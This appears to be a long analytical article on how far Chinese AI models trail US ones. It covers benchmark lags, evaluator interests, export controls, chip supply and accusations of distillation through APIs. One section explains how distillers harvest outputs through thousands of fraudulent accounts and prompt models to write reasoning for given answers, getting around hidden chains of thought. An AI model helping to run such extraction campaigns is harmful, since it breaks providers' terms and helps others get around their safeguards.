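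METR times human experts on tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5 is about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 58 minutes under METR's older method, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months earlier. METR's tasks were becoming too easy even before K3 was released. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

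### The testers' interests and the developers' claims

CAISI is not neutral. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The Commerce Secretary used an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek to claim that American AI dominates.

CAISI took steps to be fair. It committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4-Pro look bad. It also checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond. It used a prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. However, outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI tested versions of the US models that ordinary customers can't use, with some safeguards switched off.

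UK AISI has a different interest, because it warns companies and public bodies to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and a short gap makes that warning more urgent. If the two institutes' interests had distorted their results, CAISI should have found a longer lag in GLM-5.2's cyber ability than UK AISI did.

Neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai appears to have replied publicly to these findings. At launch, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it between three weeks and two months behind. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

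### What a count of months leaves out

The gap is counted from the date a US company releases a model, which can be long after the company built it. Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, but its own staff had access to a version from 24 February. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI score at 161, about the same as Fable 5's. If Mythos Preview was also at least as good as Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, K3's lag on that index grows from 1.2 months to 3.3, or to 4.7 if counted from when Anthropic's staff got access.

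Counting the models that US companies held back doesn't change K3's lag on the ECI, because older US models had already reached its score. Held-back models therefore matter most when a Chinese model seems to have almost caught up. scaling01 believes, largely from inference, that US companies were holding back more models in July because of legal uncertainty about releasing them. scaling01 also believes that US companies' more thorough safety testing might add another month to the gap.

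Chinese companies also have unreleased models, such as the one MiniMax was developing in July, but they have usually released finished models quickly. The gap between their unreleased and public models is therefore probably smaller than Anthropic's was in the spring, though no outside measurement can confirm this.

Tests can hide a lag between models when both score near the maximum. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% and Mythos Preview scored between 95% and almost 100%, with GLM-5.2 ahead on one of them. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

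A developer can also train a model towards tests it knows. *How far behind are open models* looked for signs of this in 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later. From about 110 such comparisons, the paper estimated that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

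The post suggests that open developers let test questions into their training data or tuned their models to score well on known tests. It also points to two biases that may make the lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests somewhat too long. People who run private tests often use outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower an open model's score. OpenAI also had access to some of FrontierMath, which may have helped closed models. Even so, the post suggests that the gap on real work is longer still.

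### Closing

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, has argued that the gap is closing. It estimated that Chinese models trailed US models by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea said K3 showed that Zhipu's success with GLM-5.2 was "not a one-off". In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

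These percentages do not form a single series. Stanford's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), so 3% in October was a record only on some other measure. The 3% figure also doesn't match the Intelligence Index, on which K3 and GLM-5.3 scored less than 47 in September and GPT-6 Astra scored 53, a gap of more than 11%. Converting a percentage into months also requires knowing how fast scores on that test are rising.

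UK AISI has the better evidence for this reading. It measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for those it tested this year. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) concluded that the gap between models their developers can control and models anyone can download is shrinking. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, also wrote that open models sometimes generalise less well than their scores suggest. UK AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3's result in the joint test suggests that they had not matched it by July.

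The most favourable news since August is that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached the level of an earlier closed US model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). That is shorter than K3's lag on the ECI but longer than its lag on the Intelligence Index. However, the new figure is based on a third measure, Progress Index v1, and without K3's lag on that index it doesn't show whether Moonshot has narrowed the gap.

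### Steady

Epoch's figures fit a steady gap better. Its average for Chinese models since 2023 is seven months, and its estimate for open models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. An older estimate in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on outside data, put open models four to eight months behind. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* put the gap at four months. These figures cover different groups of models, so small differences between them mean little.

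Zvi argues that K3 is roughly what one would have expected from a Moonshot model of its size, and notes that its unofficial ECI score lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. scaling01 reaches a similar conclusion by fitting trend lines to both countries' best models. The lines are about six months apart on the ECI and do not meet, but on the Intelligence Index they are 2.9 months apart, and Chinese models would overtake US ones in late 2027. Because the forecast changes this much with the index, it is weak evidence that Chinese models will soon overtake US ones.

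A steady gap also explains why K3 fell in the rankings. It was third in the world on the Intelligence Index in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story. If Chinese developers follow at a constant distance, each new model will look close to the frontier when it comes out and then slip as US companies release theirs. In the same story, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile", which fits K3's July ranking better than its September one.

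### Widening where computing power matters most

*How far behind are open models* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had since grown on both public and private benchmarks. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed linked this to export controls, the state of China's own chips and US action against distillation.

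scaling01's trend lines for individual companies give some support. Anthropic's ECI score has been rising by 25 points a year and Moonshot's by 13.8. If that continued for a year, Moonshot would need almost ten more months than before to reach Anthropic's current level. However, the 25 depends on the estimated score for Mythos Preview. Without it, Anthropic's rate is 18.1 and the extra delay is less than four months.

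The long lags tend to occur on demanding work, such as FrontierMath, PortBench and UK AISI's longer simulations. Differences in computing power could explain this, but several of these tests also use private questions, which would produce the same pattern.

Results since August are mixed. scaling01 predicted in July that nobody would talk about catching up once Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Both models were out by September, and Qwen3.8-Max then fell further behind on the harder version of the Intelligence Index. But in October, China Daily was still writing about a record-low gap. EconoTimes puts K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on that index. K3 was three points behind in August, but on an easier version.

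Measuring Moonshot's progress against a fixed target would be more informative than another ranking. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score of 161 around 23 December, with a 90% interval from 7 November to 22 February. K3.1 Pro came out three days before that interval began. If it scores 161 or more, Moonshot will have progressed faster than the trend. If no Moonshot model reaches that score by the end of February, there will be much stronger evidence than there is now that the gap is widening.

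## Chips, spending and distillation as explanations of the gap

Ahmed's November warning that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind rests on two explanations of the gap, which can both be true. Chinese developers may be short of computing power, largely because of US export controls. They may also have kept up by training on the outputs of US models, which US companies are now making harder. The summer's releases allow a partial test of each explanation.

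### What the main training runs cost

A company's total spending is a poor guide to what it spent on one model. Alibaba's capital spending also pays for a cloud business with many other customers, and neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek was listed on a stock exchange when it released its summer models. Older plans give an idea of scale. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on cloud and AI equipment. Microsoft, then OpenAI's main supplier of computing, had just said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one year, four or five times Alibaba's yearly rate. That ratio may well have changed since.

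Main training runs are easier to compare, though only as estimates. The table estimates training compute with the usual formula, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, and assumes 32 trillion tokens for every model. DeepSeek used slightly more than that for V4, and the figure is a guess for the other three models. The last column gives the cost of renting the chips at $7.19 an hour per NVIDIA B300, the late-November price reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It assumes each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed.

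| Model | Active parameters | Estimated operations | Estimated rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $5 million |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | $19 million |
| MiniMax M4 | 66 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | $25 million |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | $36 million |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | $40 million |

MiniMax raised about $600 million when it listed in January, so even the smaller companies could afford a run like these. But companies also pay for experiments, failed attempts, post-training and staff on top of the main run. MiniMax says reinforcement learning and evaluation alone take up 30 to 40% of the computing it uses for research and development. DeepSeek's famous figure of $5.6 million for training V3 covered only a single run.

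The table has no US models because the leading US developers keep the formula's inputs secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many times more computing went into Claude Fable 5 than into K3, or even whether Fable 5 took more.

### The supply of American chips

The US has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers could still buy older or weaker chips that Washington allowed and rent newer ones in other countries. Both options became more limited in November 2026.

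NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation before the B300's, to China in its third quarter. It has since stopped shipping them, even though the US government approved the sales last year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story. If each chip cost $30,000, China bought about 80,000 of them. Together, running at 40% of their rated speed, they could complete K3's main training run, as estimated above, in about a week. China as a whole therefore had enough chips to train a model of this size, but many companies share them and also need them to run experiments and serve customers.

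Renting chips abroad was legal because the controls applied to their sale and not their use. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* explains that a Chinese company barred from buying an advanced processor could still rent time on one. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop this, which took effect three days later.

Reports differ on what the rule covers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes limits on exports to data centres *in* countries under US arms embargoes, which include China. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) relays a CNN report that the limits apply to data centres that sell "significant volumes" of computing *to companies from* those countries. CNN's version fits the rule's wording better, since the passage Johnson quotes is aimed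 at "companies headquartered in countries of concern". The rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to get a licence.

Chinese developers seem to have relied heavily on rented chips. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that losing its overseas computing could stretch the usual six months between its major releases to a year or more, The Business Times reports. It also cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran NVIDIA chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Asian data centre operators have begun looking for US customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rent for a B300 fell by 7% in the weeks after the end of October. The fall is consistent with lost Chinese demand, but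 a few weeks of prices are weak evidence for it.

Some chips may also have reached China illegally. US officials are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that reportedly made $12 billion of deals for NVIDIA chips. Johnson writes that some of those chips may have gone to China. The $12 billion is five times what NVIDIA legally sold to China in its third quarter, so estimates of Chinese computing power based on official sales could be far too low.

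### Running on Chinese chips and training on them

When MiniMax released the weights of its video model H3 on 3 August, AMD, Intel and at least seven Chinese chip makers, including Huawei, Moore Threads and Biren, had already adapted their software to it. 智东西 counted 16 partners. The companies' announcements concern running the finished model, and do not show that MiniMax trained H3 on any of those chips or how many chips the makers can supply.

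Training a model demands more of a chip than running one. Besides calculating the model's output, which is all that running it requires, the chip must calculate how to change every parameter, store extra numbers for each one, and keep exchanging results with thousands of other chips for weeks. A fault in one chip can interrupt the whole run.

According to MiniMax's account of M4, Huawei's 950DT has half the memory of NVIDIA's GB300 and 13% of its computing speed. Generating text for customers usually depends more on memory than on computing speed, while a main training run depends mostly on computing speed. Chinese chips are therefore much closer to being a substitute for NVIDIA's in generating text than in training.

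MiniMax also says that M4 on the 950DT delivers three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on the GB300 when both generate 100 tokens per second for each user. This compares different models as well as different chips, and M4's attention layers read far fewer stored tokens than K3.1's. MiniMax also took the K3.1 figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis instead of measuring them. The result is good evidence for M4's design but very little evidence that the 950DT is a good chip.

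It is unclear whether MiniMax trained M4 on Chinese chips. The company says it ran into limits on "multiple chip platforms" during pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference (running the model), which implies that the main run used more than one kind of chip. But it names the 950DT and the Zhenwu M890, from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, only when it describes running the model. Reinforcement learning also involves running the model, since the model makes enormous numbers of attempts at tasks. MiniMax says M4's high throughput let it do this part of training cheaply, so Chinese chips may be contributing to training even if they cannot handle a main run.

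### What the developers say about their limits

MiniMax is the most candid of the companies about its limited compute. It titled its launch post "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints" and wrote that "persistent compute constraints make training ultra-large models extra difficult." It complains in particular about the shortage of fast memory in China, which it gives as a reason for moving most of M4's stored keys and values to solid-state drives.

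Moonshot AI's launch post for K3 does not mention a chip shortage, but some details hint at one. Moonshot tested how well K3 could speed up software for NVIDIA's Hopper chips and for those of an unnamed "alternative vendor", and chose its 4-bit number format for "broad hardware compatibility". An early version of K3 did most of the team's own work on speeding up such software. A company with plenty of the newest chips would have less reason to work with other makers' hardware.

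DeepSeek charges double during Chinese office hours, which suggests its computers are full then. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions within days of K3's launch. Limited computing capacity is not specific to China, though. Anthropic signed a computing deal with SpaceX this year to increase its capacity, and raised limits on how much customers could use Claude.

### How distillation through an API works

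Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. At each step a language model gives every possible next token x a probability p(x). In full distillation, the student sees all these probabilities and learns to match them by minimising

−Σ p(x) log q(x)

where q(x) is the student's own probability for x. An API usually returns only the token that the teacher picked. If the teacher gives one word 70%, a second 20% and a third 10%, a single reply reveals one of the three words and none of the percentages. The software company MindStudio argues on these grounds that copying text from an API isn't true distillation. The distinction matters less than it sounds. Averaged over many replies, −log q for the tokens the teacher picked approaches the sum above, so the student learns the same thing from text, only more slowly and with more noise.

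Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes two distillation methods besides copying answers. A developer can have the teacher write tens of thousands of tasks for the student to practise on, or have it grade the student's attempts against a list of criteria. In both cases, the student learns from its own trial and error, so it isn't limited to imitating the teacher.

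US companies generally hide their models' full reasoning. To get around this, distillers give a model a finished answer and ask it to write out reasoning that could have led to it. This reasoning may differ from how the model reached the answer, but it can still be a useful worked example.

API access doesn't expose a model's weights, design or training software, so the attention systems in K3 and Qwen3.8-Max didn't come from Claude this way. The amount of text it provides is also limited. US agencies accuse Chinese companies of taking "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). These figures suggest something like a thousand tokens per exchange. The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported had 151 million exchanges. Even at 10,000 tokens each, that would be 1.5 trillion tokens, about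 a twentieth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4. Distilled text therefore can't replace the main training run, but it could easily supply most of the data for post-training, where agent skills mainly come from.

### The accusations

The accusations began in February. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs, and Google reported similar activity. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said all three targeted Claude's reasoning, coding or tool use.

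In a memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that *appear* to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments (TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*). In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*).

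On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which US models each company had used. They dated Moonshot's distillation campaign against Claude and GPT from mid-2025 and Alibaba's to late 2025, and said that by mid-2026 Z.ai had harvested billions of tokens of output from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

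Anthropic's evidence for who was behind the accounts is fairly specific. The company matched internet addresses and payment methods, and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and others to senior Moonshot staff. It watched MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check the logs, and Anthropic competes with these companies and lobbies for export controls, but several US companies have reported the same behaviour. It is reasonable to believe that large-scale harvesting took place.

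Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published a measurement of how much the harvesting improved Chinese models, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about the sector as a whole. The word "core" in the advisory is therefore the least supported part of the case.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's or Bloomberg's questions about the advisory, but the Chinese government has responded. The commerce ministry said the claims about K3 lacked "any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry denied the practice and called it widespread in the same statement. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows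 countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September the ministry threatened countermeasures and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The ministry is right about the technique, but the dispute is over fake accounts and broken terms of service, which it did not address.

### K3, Qwen3.8-Max and V4-Flash

Anthropic published much larger numbers in September, and most of the activity occurred just before or during the summer's releases. The daily averages are calculated as if the campaigns dated May to July lasted all 92 days.

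| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Average per day | Nearest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Qwen3.8-Max preview, 19 July |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Kimi K3, 16 July |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | V4-Flash, 31 July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | GLM-5.3, 14 August |
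| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | – |

Only K3 has drawn a direct accusation from a US official. Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) reports that, within a week of K3's launch, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, and the US government restricted its export for a while, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Moonshot could therefore have used Fable 5's outputs in the last stage of post-training, but hardly in the main run. Older Claude models are a more plausible source of help, because Anthropic had been reporting Moonshot's traffic since February.

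Some of that traffic may also have been testing. Moonshot compared K3 with Claude on dozens of benchmarks, and one of them has 500 tasks of up to 100 steps, so a single run can take 50,000 exchanges. Repeated runs on many tests could account for a few million exchanges, though not easily for 23 million.

The case that distillation helped Qwen3.8-Max is circumstantial, but the number of exchanges makes it stronger. Anthropic says Alibaba wanted the data to train Qwen models (Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026)). The campaign targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The September total was more than five times the total in Anthropic's June letter, so either Alibaba sharply increased its use of Claude just before the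 release or Anthropic found traffic it had missed. Any exchanges from late July came too late for the preview, but Alibaba had until 12 August to finish the weights.

V4-Flash is the most interesting case because DeepSeek changed only its post-training. Its agent scores rose sharply while its factual knowledge stayed the same, which is what either distillation through an API or ordinary post-training would produce. DeepSeek's two weeks of heavy traffic must have started between 1 and 18 July, 13 to 30 days before the release on 31 July. That leaves little time to collect the data, train on it and test the result. The final V4-Pro in August or V4.1-Flash in September would have been easier to improve this way.

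### Do the predictions of a chip shortage hold?

If chips are the main limit, Chinese companies should build models that save computation and memory, and they have. But every company benefits from lower running costs, and the leading US laboratories keep their designs secret. One comparison is possible among open models. NVIDIA, which makes its own chips, activates 55 billion of Nemotron 3 Ultra's 550 billion parameters for each token, while DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, almost exactly the same size, activates 8 billion. The difference is consistent with DeepSeek having fewer chips, but a single pair of models is weak evidence. MiniMax's statement that it redesigned M4's attention because memory was scarce is better evidence, since the company explained why it made the change.

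A shortage should also slow releases, but until November there was little sign of that. DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash after 41 days, Alibaba followed Qwen3.8-Max with Qwen4-Max after 105, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 111 days after K3. Anthropic and OpenAI were updating their flagships at a similar pace. However, a new version does not always require a new main training run, so quick updates can hide a shortage that affects only the largest runs.

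The first clear delay is at Z.ai, which had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. On 23 November it instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. Z.ai said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new chip rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027, but attributed part of the existing delay to better defences against distillation.

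### Do the predictions about distillation hold?

If distillation drives Chinese progress, Chinese models' scores should rise after each major US release. No published study appears to have tested this directly. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day shows that it followed US releases closely, but not that its scores rose as a result. K3 offers a rough check on the strongest version of the claim, that five weeks of access to Fable 5 was enough to copy most of its ability. If that were true, K3 should have been close to Fable 5 on every measure, but on the broad ECI it was only about as good as a US model from February.

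Distilled models should also do worse on unfamiliar tasks, where they have no examples to imitate. Researchers have tested this at least indirectly, and it mostly holds. *How far behind are open models* found that open models lagged further on private benchmarks than on public ones, and CAISI found the same kind of weakness on PortBench. However, GLM-5.3 came close to the leaders on the private tasks of AutomationBench-AA. K3 also took first place in Arena's ranking for web-interface code when it launched (Ji and Pedone, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*), and Arena's visitors write their own requests.

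This test can't single out distillation, because other explanations predict the same weakness. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* expected K3 to fall short of Claude Opus on agent tasks for which Moonshot couldn't train it thoroughly by trial and error. That would be a limit of Moonshot's own post-training and would apply even if the company had never used Claude. Training on leaked benchmark questions would also produce much the same results.

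A better test is whether Chinese progress slows when developers have fewer outputs to train on. In October, Anthropic said its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes. The advisory had gone further and suggested that companies secretly give suspected distillers altered answers. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) had doubted in July that such efforts would succeed. If Anthropic's figures are right and distillation is the core of Chinese development, progress should have slowed this autumn. Z.ai's delay is consistent with a slowdown. K3.1 Pro and M4, both released after the safeguards, are evidence against one, although Moonshot and MiniMax could have trained them on outputs they had already collected.

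Models that Chinese companies begin training in 2027 will lack that stockpile of fresh outputs and will also be affected by the new chip rule, so if they are late or weak, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible. The timing is clearer in Z.ai's case, because GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule for other reasons when the rule took effect. The clearest test will be Moonshot's next major model, which would arrive in about May 2027 if the company kept to its usual pace after K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot loses its overseas computing and still releases the model by then, the chip shortage will have mattered less than its own insiders expect.
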